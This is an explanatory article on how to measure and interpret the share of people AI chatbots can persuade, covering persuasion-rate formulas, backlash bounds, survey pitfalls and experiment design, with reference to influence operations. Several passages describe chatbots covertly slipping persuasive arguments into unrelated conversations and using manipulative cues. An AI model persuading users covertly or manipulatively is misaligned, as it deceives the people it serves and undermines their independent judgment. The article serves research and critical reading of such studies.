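# The Share of People AI Can Persuade on an Issue, and What It Means for Information Warfare

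## What it means to say AI can sway a share of people

AI persuasion is the use of AI systems, mostly chatbots, to change what people believe, prefer or do. Researchers usually study it by having people chat with a chatbot about a political question and then asking how much they agree with a statement. A campaign manager, a hostile state or a regulator wants to learn from this research what fraction of a population would change position on an issue because of a particular system. That fraction is called the swayable share.

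Advertisers ask what share of people they can persuade. The question became pressing for AI partly because people building the systems began to predict that the share would be large. On 25 October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote on social media that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion" well before it surpassed humans in general intelligence, and that this might have strange results. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, pairs that post with one from October 2026 in which Elon Musk predicted that super-persuasive machines would overwhelm a great many people, possibly including himself. The worry extends to accidental persuasion, which troubles Altman more than an intentional takeover, according to the summary published with Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025).

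Altman's sentence could mean that AI beats the best human persuaders in a conversation, or that it moves more of the public than any human campaign could. The first has happened. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which AI systems out-persuaded professional canvassers and world championship debaters. Tadepalli looked for signs of the second in the 2026 US midterm elections and found none. Most of the confusion about AI persuasion comes from treating evidence for the first claim as evidence for the second.

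### Five things to fix first

The question of what share of people AI can persuade can't be answered without specifying the population, the issue, the dividing line between positions, the kind of contact people have with the AI, and when their opinions are measured.

A share of people swayed that holds for those who answer surveys for money may be wrong for registered voters or for all the adults of a country. Google DeepMind researchers ran similar tests in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports significant differences between the countries and warns that results from one region may not carry over to another.

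The share of people AI can persuade depends on the issue, because people hold some opinions loosely and see others as part of who they are. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested arguments about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. They chose it partly because American politicians rarely discuss it, so many voters have no settled view. A share measured on basic income therefore shouldn't be assumed to hold for abortion.

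Measuring the share of people persuaded also requires deciding where support begins. Velez and colleagues treated a basic income of $1,500 a month as if it were on a ballot and counted neutral answers as votes against. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, used the same cutoff for immigration policy, counting any degree of support as support and indifference as opposition. Under this rule, a person who moves one step on a five-point scale, from "neutral" to "agree", counts as persuaded, while a person who moves two steps, from "strongly disagree" to "neutral", does not. If neutral answers counted as support instead, only the second person would count as persuaded.

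The kind of contact people have with an AI can matter more than any other factor. In overt persuasion, the conversation openly aims to change someone's mind on the issue. In stealth persuasion, the AI slips arguments into conversations about other things without telling the user. Velez and colleagues tested both on basic income. One overt conversation moved answers to a ballot-style question by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved them by about 1 point, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither figure alone is "the effect of AI on opinion about basic income", because each applies to only one kind of contact.

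Finally, the share persuaded depends on when it is measured. Chen and colleagues found that support rose by about 13 percentage points immediately after contact, but the rise was only about 5 points a month later. Which figure matters depends on the persuader's goal. A campaign that talks to voters in September needs the change to last until November, while someone trying to start a bank run may need it to last only an afternoon.

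Published claims rarely specify all five. An example of one that does, with invented numbers, is that 4 percent of adults living in Ohio would move from not supporting a carbon tax to supporting it because of one ten-minute overt conversation with a given chatbot, as measured a month later.

### Points on a scale and people across a line

In most experiments, participants read a statement and rate their agreement with it on a scale from 0 (none) to 100 (complete). Akbulut and colleagues used such a scale before and after the conversation.

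Comparing a person's two answers isn't enough to measure persuasion, because answers also change for other reasons. People drift between surveys, hear the news, or answer differently because a question has made them think. Some guess what the researcher hopes to hear and say it. Researchers therefore randomly assign people either to talk to the persuasive chatbot or to join a control group, which gets no persuasion. With enough participants, the two groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, and drift or news affects both equally. Any later gap between them comes from the persuasion. The control group often chats too, about an unrelated topic, so that both groups have the experience of chatting. Velez and colleagues had their control group discuss impressions of autumn.

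The measured effect of AI persuasion depends on what the control group did. In the DeepMind study, the control group read information cards that the researchers had selected to favour one side, so the gap between the groups measures how much more a conversation sways people than one-sided cards do. The gap would probably have been wider if the control group had received no message.

The usual result is an average shift, the difference in mean agreement between the persuaded group and the control group, in points. An average shift of 10 points does not mean that 10 percent of people changed their minds. Suppose that anything above 50 counts as support, and take three invented groups of 100 people:

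- Everyone starts at 45 and moves to 55. All 100 cross the line.
- Everyone starts at 20 and moves to 30. They are all a little less hostile, and nobody crosses.
- Ten people go from 0 to 100 and the other ninety stay where they were. Ten cross.

The average shift is 10 points in all three cases, but the share of people who change sides is 100 percent, zero and 10 percent, respectively. Calculating that share from an average shift requires knowing where people started and how unevenly they moved. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, compares a shift of about 10 points to going from mild opposition to lukewarm feeling, which often doesn't mean changing sides.

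Counting the people who change sides helps, but it can hide movement in the opposite direction. No one can observe the same person both with and without the conversation, so an experiment compares the percentage of supporters in two groups. The difference is the net change, which is the number of people who moved towards the position minus the number who moved away. If a chatbot wins over 15 people in 100 and drives away 5 supporters, the experiment will show a gain of 10, although 20 people changed their position. A campaign cares about the net gain because that is what shows up in the vote, but someone worried about a society's stability may care more about the total.

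Reports also differ in which group they take the share of. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2018) defines the persuasion rate as a share of only the people who would not have taken the position without the message, so it is higher than the same change measured as a share of the whole population.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

A person may change their answer because of a good argument or a dirty trick. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as influence on belief or action that a person could, at least in theory, resist. This includes both rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's ability to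 decide well. The paper treats deception as manipulation that plants a false belief. Someone can also manipulate without deceiving, for instance by exploiting a person's fear while saying nothing untrue.

Other writers define persuasion differently. Simon reserves the word for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as separate. The review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) finds that some researchers make this distinction and others don't, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a dispute among philosophers over whether deception is a kind of manipulation or manipulation is a kind of deception. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, uses a much broader definition that includes capturing attention, building relationships and inventing new ideologies. Linch rates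 current AI under that definition as somewhere between the median person and the median professional, well below what the conversation experiments alone would suggest. People who agree on the experimental results can therefore still disagree about how persuasive AI is, because they define persuasion differently.

When counting people, it is practical to use "persuasion" in the umbrella sense, which covers both rational persuasion and manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the two are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite the proven health benefits of exercise and shame the client's body in the same session. A chatbot instructed to change someone's mind will often mix methods too. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" because either method could have changed a person's belief. They counted manipulative cues separately and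 found that how often a model used them did not consistently predict how often it succeeded. The size of the swayable share therefore does not establish whether a chatbot used manipulative methods.

Stealth persuasion, in which a chatbot hides its instructions to persuade, is hard to classify. Its arguments may all be true, and a user would not object to the same arguments in a newspaper. But Akbulut and colleagues count persuasion as rational only if its goals are transparent, so stealth persuasion does not meet their definition.

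### Influence operations and information warfare

An influence operation is a coordinated, usually covert effort to change what a population believes or does. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines it by its covert or deceptive character, regardless of whether the message is true or who sends it. A government that spreads accurate stories about a rival through fake local accounts is therefore running an influence operation. A dishonest advertisement that a party broadcasts under its own name would not qualify as covert, because the sender is disclosed.

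Influence operations do not always aim to change opinions. Some try to stir up people who already agree, and others try to distract an audience from an unwelcome story. In 2021 Twitter removed a campaign in support of the Tanzanian government whose operators had filed false copyright complaints against activists' accounts, a tactic that silences opponents without persuading anyone.

Information warfare is the broader use of information by states or organised groups to weaken or steer an opponent. The US government has no official definition of it. The Congressional Research Service's *Information Warfare* (2018) treats it as a strategy, carried out through information operations, that includes both defence and attack. Its *Defense Primer* (2024) adds that true information can serve the purpose, sometimes better than lies. The goal may simply be confusion, since leaders who face a stream of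 contradictory reports and angry factions on both sides of an issue may be unable to act. Goldstein and colleagues describe a related harm, in which people begin to doubt even credible sources although their views have not changed.

The swayable share covers only one of these routes, so information warfare could badly harm a country even if almost none of its citizens changed their position on any issue.

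### From people reached to people who stay changed

When the aim is to change positions, though, the share depends on how many people are reached, how many of those engage, how many of those change position, and how many stay changed. Chen and colleagues use a shorter version from the political scientist John Zaller, in which a voter must first receive a message and then accept it. With chatbots it helps to split each of those steps in two. Exposure means receiving the persuasive message itself, so a person who has only seen an advertisement for a chatbot has not yet been exposed. A person who changes their mind may also change it back within days. Retention is the fraction of the immediate effect still present at a later survey.

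Suppose a country has 10 million adults, and a group that wants to end a military alliance buys advertisements inviting people to discuss it with a chatbot. 2 million adults see an advertisement, and one in a hundred of them, or 20,000 people, starts a conversation. The chatbot is very persuasive, and 20 percent of those people, or 4,000, switch from supporting the alliance to opposing it because of the conversation. Three months later, half of them still hold the new view. The chatbot has then changed the views of 2,000 people, or 0.02 percent of the country's adults.

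One in a hundred is a realistic estimate of how many people will talk to a political chatbot when invited. When Chen and colleagues advertised one on Meta's platforms and offered a dollar for a conversation, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 wrote at least two messages, slightly under 1 percent. Tadepalli cites a 2026 campaign in which chatbots texted voters and 1.7 percent replied. An operator who already controls a popular chatbot doesn't have to pay for advertising, but the subject still has to come up. In the stealth trial, 40 percent of the users whom the chatbot was supposed to persuade never had a conversation that mentioned basic income.

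Each fraction in the chain applies only to the people who passed the previous step, and those people are not a random sample. Someone who clicks on an advertisement to argue about a military alliance may be easier to persuade than someone who scrolls past, or may be harder to persuade because they came to win the argument. A conversion rate measured on paid study participants may not hold for either of them.

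The number of people who talk to a chatbot also limits what better persuasion can achieve by itself. If the invented chatbot converted everyone who talked to it, the number of people lastingly persuaded would rise fivefold, to 10,000, or 0.1 percent of adults. If everyone who saw the advertisement talked to the chatbot, and it were no more persuasive than before, the number would instead rise a hundredfold.

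## Calculating the share persuaded

With a real campaign, a researcher usually has to run that calculation backwards. Election records give the turnout of a whole town and a canvasser's log gives the number of doors that opened, but no record exists of whose mind changed. Economists fill the gap with a formula that DellaVigna and Kaplan introduced in 2007 in a study of Fox News. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, used it to compare advertising, canvassing, news media and fundraising with one another. It gives the persuasion rate, f:

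f = (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

T stands for the treatment group, the people the campaign tried to reach, and C for the control group. The shares of each group that did what the campaign wanted, such as voting, are yT and yC. The shares that received the message are eT and eC, and y0 is the share that would have acted without it. Dividing by eT − eC adjusts for people the message never reached, and dividing by 1 − y0 excludes people who would have acted anyway.

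In either group, the people who act are those who would have acted anyway plus those the message persuaded, so y = y0 + e × f × (1 − y0). Subtracting the control group's equation from the treatment group's and solving for f gives the formula. This derivation assumes that exposure is random and that f is the same for everyone. Researchers rarely know y0, so they use yC instead, which is safe if hardly anyone in the control group got the message or if the message had little effect.

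In 1998 Gerber and Green tested door-to-door canvassing on voters in New Haven, Connecticut. Turnout was 47.2 percent in the treatment group and 44.8 percent in the control group, a difference of 2.4 points. But canvassers reached only 27.9 percent of the treatment group, so the effect on the people they reached was 2.4 divided by 0.279, or 8.6 points. Some of those people would have voted anyway. In the control group 55.2 percent did not vote, and dividing 8.6 by 0.552 gives a persuasion rate of about 15.6 percent. The canvass therefore moved 2.4 percent of the whole treatment group, but about one in six of the people reached who would not otherwise have voted.

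DellaVigna and Gentzkow's table of such rates includes these:

| Message | Acted, treatment group | Acted, control group | Extra share reached | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canvassing at the door, New Haven (turnout) | 47.2% | 44.8% | 27.9% | 15.6% |
| One to three mailed cards, New Haven (turnout) | 42.8% | 42.2% | 100% (assumed) | 1.0% |
| Phone calls by a youth campaign, four cities (turnout) | 71.1% | 66.0% | 73.7% | 20.4% |
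| Phone calls to 18–30-year-olds, two cities (turnout) | 41.6% | 40.5% | 41.4% | 4.5% |
| Unsurprising newspaper endorsement of Al Gore | 75.5% | 75.0% | 100% | 2.0% |
| Surprising newspaper endorsement of Al Gore | 55.1% | 52.0% | 100% | 6.5% |
| Fundraising at the door for a university centre | 10.8% | 0% (assumed) | 36.3% | 29.7% |

The 1.0 percent for mailed cards is a minimum, because nobody knows how many people read them. If only half did, the rate would be about 2 percent.

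A message can have a high persuasion rate even when it changes the overall outcome only slightly. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give a hypothetical example of a mailing that reaches only a tenth of the treatment group and raises the group's turnout by 1 percentage point, in a place where 80 percent would vote anyway. The persuasion rate is 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50 percent. Changing the denominator can also reverse the ranking of two groups. In a trial by a women's clothing retailer, sending extra catalogues raised the share who bought something by 2.8 points among occasional customers and 2.3 points among frequent customers. But the persuasion rate was higher among frequent customers, at 6.9 percent against 4.2 percent, because fewer of them were left to persuade.

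The persuasion rate is an average over the people a particular campaign reached. DellaVigna and Gentzkow don't claim that it would stay the same if the campaign tried to reach everyone else.

Most AI experiments need only part of the formula, because everyone in the persuasion group talks to the chatbot and nobody in the control group does. The share persuaded is then f = (yT − yC) / (1 − yC). The full formula is needed when people can avoid the message, as many users did in the stealth trial by Velez and colleagues.

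Some published studies use the term differently. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) uses "persuasion rate" for the raw share of shoppers who picked a sponsored book out of five, which was 61.1 percent in its most effective set-up. Random picking would have produced 20 percent, so the rate under DellaVigna and Gentzkow's definition would be (61.1 − 20) / 80, or about 51 percent.

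### Why the formula can give more than 100 percent

In *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, the economists Sung Jae Jun and Sokbae Lee start from a definition and ask when the formula matches it. Let Y(1) be what a person would do with the message and Y(0) what the same person would do without it, with 1 meaning that they take the position and 0 that they don't. The persuasion rate is then

P(Y(1) = 1 | Y(0) = 0)

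or the probability that someone takes the position with the message, given that they would not take it without. As a probability, it can't exceed one.

The usual formula can give a share above 100 percent because its two parts may describe different people. Suppose canvassers visit 100 voters and 20 open the door. None of the 20 would otherwise have voted, and the canvassers persuade 9 of them. Of the 80 who don't open, 60 vote regardless. Turnout is 69 percent, against 60 percent in an identical control group. The formula takes the effect on people who opened the door, 9 / 20 = 45 percent, and divides it by the proportion of non-voters in the whole control group, 0.40, which gives 112.5 percent. The correct figure for the people at the door is 45 percent, since all of them were non-voters who could be persuaded. If most of them had been regular voters, the formula could have given too low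 a figure instead.

Jun and Lee found a real case in which the usual formula gives an impossible persuasion rate, 110 percent. The data come from an experiment that gave some Virginians a free subscription to *The Washington Post* before the 2005 election for governor. Jun and Lee counted people as exposed if they read a newspaper at least several times a week. In the part of the sample they analysed, about 35 percent of the people offered the subscription voted for the Democrat, against 30 percent of the control group. The subscription had raised regular reading only from 50 to 56 percent. Jun and Lee's own method puts the persuasion rate for the whole sample between 7 and 63 percent. For people who read a newspaper only because of the free subscription, they estimate 81 percent, but the 80 percent confidence interval runs from 12 to 100 percent.

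DellaVigna and Gentzkow had calculated 19.5 percent from the same experiment, because they counted anyone who accepted the subscription as exposed. Whether a person "received" a message is often a judgment call, and here that judgment changed the result severalfold.

For New Haven, Jun and Lee calculate two minimum rates to compare with the 15.6 percent figure. Among people whom the canvassers reached because of the experiment, the rate was at least 8.6 percent, and exactly that if none of them would have voted otherwise. Among all New Haven voters, it was at least 4.3 percent, and exactly that if canvassing could not have persuaded anyone else. Turnout and contact rates alone can't rule out much higher figures. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* concludes that the usual measure "often overstates" the causal rate. Researchers can correct this by recording who received the message and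 what each recipient did, then dividing by the number of non-voters among the people reached. Chatbot operators have an advantage because their logs show exactly who had the conversation.

### When a message repels people

Jun and Lee assume no backlash in their estimates, meaning that the message never moves anyone away from the position it promotes. *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Jun and Lee, 2025) lists distrust, annoyance and a sense of coercion as reasons a message might cause backlash.

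Suppose that 40 percent of people support a policy without the message and 52 percent support it with the message. Under the no-backlash assumption, the extra 12 points came from the 60 percent who were not already supporters, so the persuasion rate is 12 / 60, or 20 percent. Without that assumption, the same two percentages fit very different populations. The table divides 100 people into the groups that Jun and Lee (2026), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences*, distinguish:

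| | Nobody repelled | Ten people repelled | All supporters repelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support it either way | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Support it only with the message | 12 | 22 | 52 |
| Support it only without the message | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| Support it neither way | 48 | 38 | 8 |
| Persuasion rate | 20% | 37% | 87% |
| People who changed position | 12 | 32 | 92 |

In every column, support is 40 percent without the message and 52 percent with it, a net change of 12 people, but the number who changed position ranges from 12 to 92. If an experiment reports only the two levels of support, the persuasion rate could therefore be anywhere from 20 percent, (0.52 − 0.40) / 0.60, to about 87 percent, 0.52 / 0.60. If support had fallen, the lower limit would be zero, because the message might have persuaded nobody.

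The 87 percent is arithmetically possible but hard to believe, because the message would have to drive away every existing supporter while converting almost everyone else. An assumption weaker than no backlash rules out most of the range. *Bounding Causal Effects for Ordinal Outcomes Under Positive Dependence* (2026) develops assumptions of this kind for medical trials, where a patient who would do well without a treatment is more likely than average to do well with it. In the policy example, this means existing supporters are at least as likely as the average person to support the policy after hearing the message. At least 52 percent of the 40 existing supporters, or about 21 people, then stay. So at most 31 of the 52 people who support the policy afterward can be converts, and the persuasion rate can't exceed 52 percent.

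AI experiments can often improve on this because researchers usually record people's opinions before the conversation. They can then compare how often people who already supported the chatbot's position abandon it in the chatbot and control groups. If the rate is higher in the chatbot group, the chatbot has repelled some supporters, and the difference between the rates is the minimum share it repelled. If the rates are equal, large-scale backlash is unlikely, although the chatbot could still have driven away a few supporters while keeping a few others who would have changed their minds.

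### Looking forward and looking back

Jun and Lee call the rate described so far the forward rate. It is the fraction of people the message persuaded among those who would not have held the position without it. They also define a backward rate, which is the fraction of people holding the position after receiving the message who would not hold it otherwise. If support rises from 40 to 52 percent with no backlash, the forward rate is 12 / 60, or 20 percent, and the backward rate is 12 / 52, or 23 percent.

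The two rates are close in that example only because opinion was evenly divided. A message that raises support for a fringe idea from 2 to 7 percent has a forward rate of about 5 percent and a backward rate of 71 percent. It persuaded few people, but most of the idea's supporters now believe it because of the message. A message that raises support for a popular idea from 90 to 95 percent has a forward rate of 50 percent and a backward rate of about 5 percent.

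A persuader choosing a method needs the forward rate, but the backward rate is more useful for assigning responsibility. For example, a court or an electoral commission might investigate how many of a movement's followers support it because of a covert chatbot. The backward rate corresponds to what the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls the probability of necessity, a concept with uses in law.

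Jun and Lee illustrate the forward rate with a reform of political education in Chinese high schools. If the new textbooks changed few students' attitudes, either most students already held the desired views or the textbooks failed to persuade those who didn't. Better targeting might help in the first case, and different textbooks in the second. Unlike the average effect alone, the forward rate can distinguish between these cases.

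For the same reason, a low average effect should not by itself reassure anyone. *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions* (Jun and Lee, 2025) re-examined 56 television debates in seven countries. Watching a debate raised the share of people whose stated intention matched their eventual vote by at most 0.7 percentage points. Among people whose intention would not otherwise have matched, watching made at most about 3 percent match. That share is over four times the average effect, though still small.

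### From points on a scale to people

All these calculations need a yes-or-no outcome, but many AI experiments report an average shift instead. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) measures the effect on British adults as a difference in mean agreement, reported in percentage points ("pp"). For the model GPT-4o, it reports a 2.94 pp advantage for a conversation over a written message, which means 2.94 points of agreement, not 2.94 percent of people.

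The same shift can carry everyone across the line or nobody, depending on where people start. But the average shift on a 0–100 scale exactly equals the net change in the percentage of people above the line, averaged over every possible position of the line. If everyone moves from 45 to 55, they all cross any line between those two scores and nobody crosses a line elsewhere. Those scores span a tenth of the scale, so the average is 10 percent. If everyone moves from 20 to 30, the average is again 10 percent, but people cross only lines between 20 and 30, far from the middle.

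Reading "10 points" as "10 percent of people" is right on average across all possible lines, but it may be badly wrong for the line that matters. The error depends mostly on how many people start near that line. If people near it move about as much as everyone else, a 10-point shift moves about as many people across as started within 10 points below it. That might be 15 percent of the population on one issue, but perhaps only 3 percent on an issue that has split people into two hostile camps.

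In the basic income experiment by Velez and colleagues, the share persuaded was larger than the shift on the attitude scale. An overt conversation moved people by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, about 12 percent of its length, and produced a 21-point change on the ballot-style question. In a presidential election, the share may be smaller than the shift. When chatbots argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, the effects on candidate preference were around 2 or 3 points out of 100. In the published peer-review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), a referee objected that someone who moves from 100 to 98 has conceded very little, and asked how many people had crossed 50.

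Researchers can make the conversion unnecessary by publishing the percentage of people in each group who gave each answer. Readers can then choose which answers to count as agreement.

### Neutral answers, undecided voters and people who stay at home

Here is what such a table looks like for an invented experiment with a five-point scale:

| Answer | Control group | Persuasion group |
|---|---|---|
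| Strongly disagree | 20% | 16% |
| Disagree | 20% | 16% |
| Neutral | 20% | 24% |
| Agree | 25% | 27% |
| Strongly agree | 15% | 17% |

If neutral answers count as opposition, support rises from 40 to 44 percent, and the persuasion rate is 4 / 60, or about 7 percent. If neutral answers count as support, it rises from 60 to 68 percent, and the persuasion rate is 8 / 40, or 20 percent. The second rate is three times the first, though the answers are the same, because this chatbot was better at moving opponents to neutral than at moving people to support. A researcher who chose the cut-off after seeing the results could report whichever rate was more striking. *Bounding Causal Effects for Ordinal Outcomes Under Positive Dependence* avoids this problem in its medical example by giving the effect at every possible cut-off.

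Dropping the neutral answers causes a worse problem, because the chatbot changes who counts as having an opinion. The two remaining groups are no longer alike, so random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison. Among people with an opinion, support rises from 50 percent to about 58 percent, and that rise of about 8 points is twice the gain in actual supporters.

Undecided voters raise the same difficulty. In the debate study, Jun and Lee counted an undecided answer as a failure to match the eventual vote. Someone who was undecided before the debate and named their eventual choice after it therefore counted as moved, even though they had not given up an earlier choice.

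In an election, the persuasion rate depends on whether nonvoters are counted. Suppose that 30 of 100 adults would vote for candidate A, 40 would vote for candidate B, and 30 would stay at home, and that a message raises A's total to 35. Counting everyone who wouldn't have voted for A, the persuasion rate is 5 / 70, or about 7 percent. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* offers an alternative that includes only people who would have voted for someone else. If all five new votes came from B's supporters, that rate is 5 / 40, or 12.5 percent. If all five came from people who would have stayed at home, it is zero. A voter who switches from B to A changes the margin by two votes, while a nonvoter who decides to vote for A changes it by one.

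### Answers that change by themselves

*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) shows roughly how much answers drift without persuasion. In a control group that did not talk to the AI, opinions before and after had a correlation of .94, where 1 would mean a perfect match in ranking and spacing. Even answers this stable can produce a surprising number of apparent conversions. If opinions followed a bell curve centred on the dividing line, about 11 percent of people would be on the other side the second time, half of them in each direction. Fewer would cross on a polarised issue, where most people are far from the line.

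Under those assumptions, roughly one in nine initial opponents would seem to have changed sides without hearing an argument. Total support would hardly change, because about as many supporters would seem to have switched the other way. But a researcher who looked only at the opponents would count every random switch as persuasion. To correct for this, the researcher can subtract the percentage of initial opponents in a control group who also switched.

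Random changes can also shift the total when one side is larger. If 80 people oppose a policy and 20 support it, and a tenth of each side answers differently the second time, 8 people join the supporters and 2 leave. Support rises from 20 to 26 percent even though no one was persuaded. Careless answers make the measured effect smaller than the real one. If 5 percent of the people on each side tick the wrong box, a true gain of 12 points is measured as 10.8.

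### Reading "one in N changed their vote"

News reports on the Harris and Trump experiment gave different figures for the share persuaded. Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters*, a digest of an article in The Atlantic, gives one in 35 for the pro-Trump chatbot and one in 21 for the pro-Harris one. The New York Times story *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025) gives one in 25 for the United States as a whole.

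The supplement to *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), the published study, gives results for everyone who talked to each chatbot. The share who said they would vote for Trump rose by 1.41 points, or one person in 71, after talking to the pro-Trump chatbot. The share for Harris rose by 2.13 points, or one in 47, after talking to the pro-Harris chatbot. The Atlantic's figures count only people who had said they would not vote for the candidate, which roughly doubles the rate because about half the participants started on each side.

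Lin and colleagues also compared people who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot with people who talked to the pro-Harris one. The gap in Trump's support was 2.22 points, or one in 45. This gap is wider because it combines the support Trump gained from one chatbot with the support he lost from the other. One in 35, one in 45 and one in 71 are thus all correct figures for the same chatbot in the same experiment.

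Anyone who meets a claim of this kind can check the following:

- One in N of whom? If the figure covers only people who didn't already support the candidate, multiply it by their share of the population. One in 35 of half the voters is one in 70 of all voters.
- Compared with what? A before-and-after count of initial opponents includes people who would have changed their answer anyway. A comparison between two opposing chatbots adds their effects together. A control group that heard no persuasion gives the cleanest figure.
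- Did the count subtract people who moved the other way? If not, it overstates the gain in votes.
- Where did undecided people and non-voters go? A campaign that turns "don't know" into "yes" has done something easier than turning "no" into "yes".
- Does "percent" refer to people or to points on a scale? If it is an average shift, look for the percentages giving each answer.
- Did everyone counted receive the message? A rate for people who had the conversation will be far too high for everyone who could have had it.
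- How wide is the margin of error? "One in 71" sounds exact, but the 95 percent confidence interval around Lin and colleagues' 1.41 points runs from 0.57 to 2.26, which is anything from one in 175 to one in 44.

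## Designing an experiment that measures persuasion

Researchers have to address several of these problems before the experiment starts, because no calculation can make up for a missing control group afterwards. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with five kinds of human persuader in 16,088 conversations about British politics. It used the standard design, in which participants are randomly assigned and answer the same questions before and after. Each part of that design involves choices, some of which can change the result severalfold.

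### Which issue, and which side

The choice of issue can more than triple the measured effect. In a March 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, chatbots built on the same model raised support by 20 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition, but only 6 points for letting transgender people use the restroom that matches the gender they live as.

Who picks the issues also matters. Hackenburg and colleagues let champion debaters vote on the positions they expected to argue best, and all the other persuaders then argued the same ten. This gave the humans a fair chance against AI, but positions picked because they are easy to argue probably produce larger shifts than a random sample of political questions would.

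If the chatbot argues the same side to everyone, the comparison with the control group gives the net change for the whole sample, but many participants already agree with it and have little room to move. The chatbot can instead argue against whatever each person believes. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) did this in the second of two experiments in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, because they worried that some models might be better at arguing one side than the other. They left the neutral option out of the opening question so that everyone had a view to argue against.

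When an experiment tests a model on both sides of an issue, its average mixes people pushed in opposite directions, whereas a campaign pushes in only one. To estimate the share of people a campaign could sway, researchers must report the results for each side separately. They must also split the control group by opening opinion in the same way, so that they don't count random changes in people's answers as persuasion.

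### Whom to recruit, and how many

Most of these experiments recruit through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Recruiting this way is quick and cheap. Chen and colleagues put the full cost of one chatbot conversation there at about $2.39, including the participant's payment. But people who sign up to answer questions for money may be unusually willing to listen to a chatbot. When the same researchers recruited through Meta instead, 59 percent of those who opened the chat typed nothing. They also compared transcripts and found the Prolific participants more willing to engage.

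Weighting the sample to match the population in age, sex and past vote corrects for those traits, but not for willingness to argue with a chatbot. Researchers can also check whether the result holds across different kinds of participant. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's lead over humans was statistically significant in 45 of 49 subgroups, and it held in participants' first sessions, before they had any practice. This suggests that the lead isn't confined to one age group or ideology, but it is weaker evidence about people who are unwilling to argue with a chatbot, because all 49 subgroups consist of volunteers. The best check is to recruit some participants by another route and compare the results, which is expensive when most of them type nothing.

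An experiment with more participants can detect smaller effects. If opinion is evenly split and each group has 500 people, the margin of error on the difference in support is about 6 percentage points. With 5,000 in each group, it is about 2. Researchers can also detect smaller effects by asking for opinions before the conversation, because they can then subtract most of the variation that already existed between people. If earlier and later answers on a scale have a correlation of .94, as in the control group mentioned above, the margin of error on the average shift falls to about a third of what it would be without the earlier answers.

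### What the control group does

The control activity should resemble the persuasive one in everything except the persuasion. Chen and colleagues showed their control group a video on an unrelated topic, while Hackenburg and colleagues had theirs chat with GPT-4o about something non-political. The video costs less, but it requires no typing, so people who dislike typing may quit the chatbot group and stay in the control group. With a neutral chat, the same kinds of people quit both groups.

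An experiment that compares AI only with another form of persuasion, such as the DeepMind study's one-sided cards, can't measure the share of people AI can sway, because both groups may have changed their views a lot.

### One message or a conversation

If every participant reads the same message, researchers know exactly what each one received, but the result depends on that one text, which may be unusually good or bad. Argyle (2025) suggests having AI write many versions in a consistent tone and style, so that the result reflects the method of persuasion rather than one author's phrasing.

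Chen and colleagues argue that single messages may understate what chatbots can do, since a chatbot can respond to a person's particular doubts. The evidence is mixed. GPT-4o moved British adults about 3 points further in conversation than with a single written message. But *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which long exchanges and tailored messages did no better than one basic argument. The safest course is to test whichever form the persuader would use.

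Conversations also let participants decide how much persuasion they get. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, let people stop after two exchanges. The analysis should include everyone who started a conversation, because counting only the long ones would select for people who enjoyed the argument.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an early single-message study in 2024. As Chen and colleagues describe it, participants rated a claim, such as that college athletes should not get salaries, then read an argument by a human or an AI and rated the claim again. Linch summarises the result as rough parity between Claude 3 and the human writers. The study measured changes of opinion, which not every company's test does. But Chen and colleagues found the design unclear and noticed that people who read human arguments were much more likely to have taken part more than once. The analysis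 also compared AI and human arguments across all claims instead of claim by claim, so the AI would have looked better than it was if the human writers happened to get harder claims.

### What to ask

Closely related questions can give different shares. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the chatbot argued only for in-state tuition. Support for that rose by about 16 percentage points, support for giving the same students the benefits that citizens get rose by 12, and support for government help with college costs rose by about 10. A researcher who asks only about the exact statement the chatbot defended will find the largest share, which is the right one to use only if people will vote on that statement.

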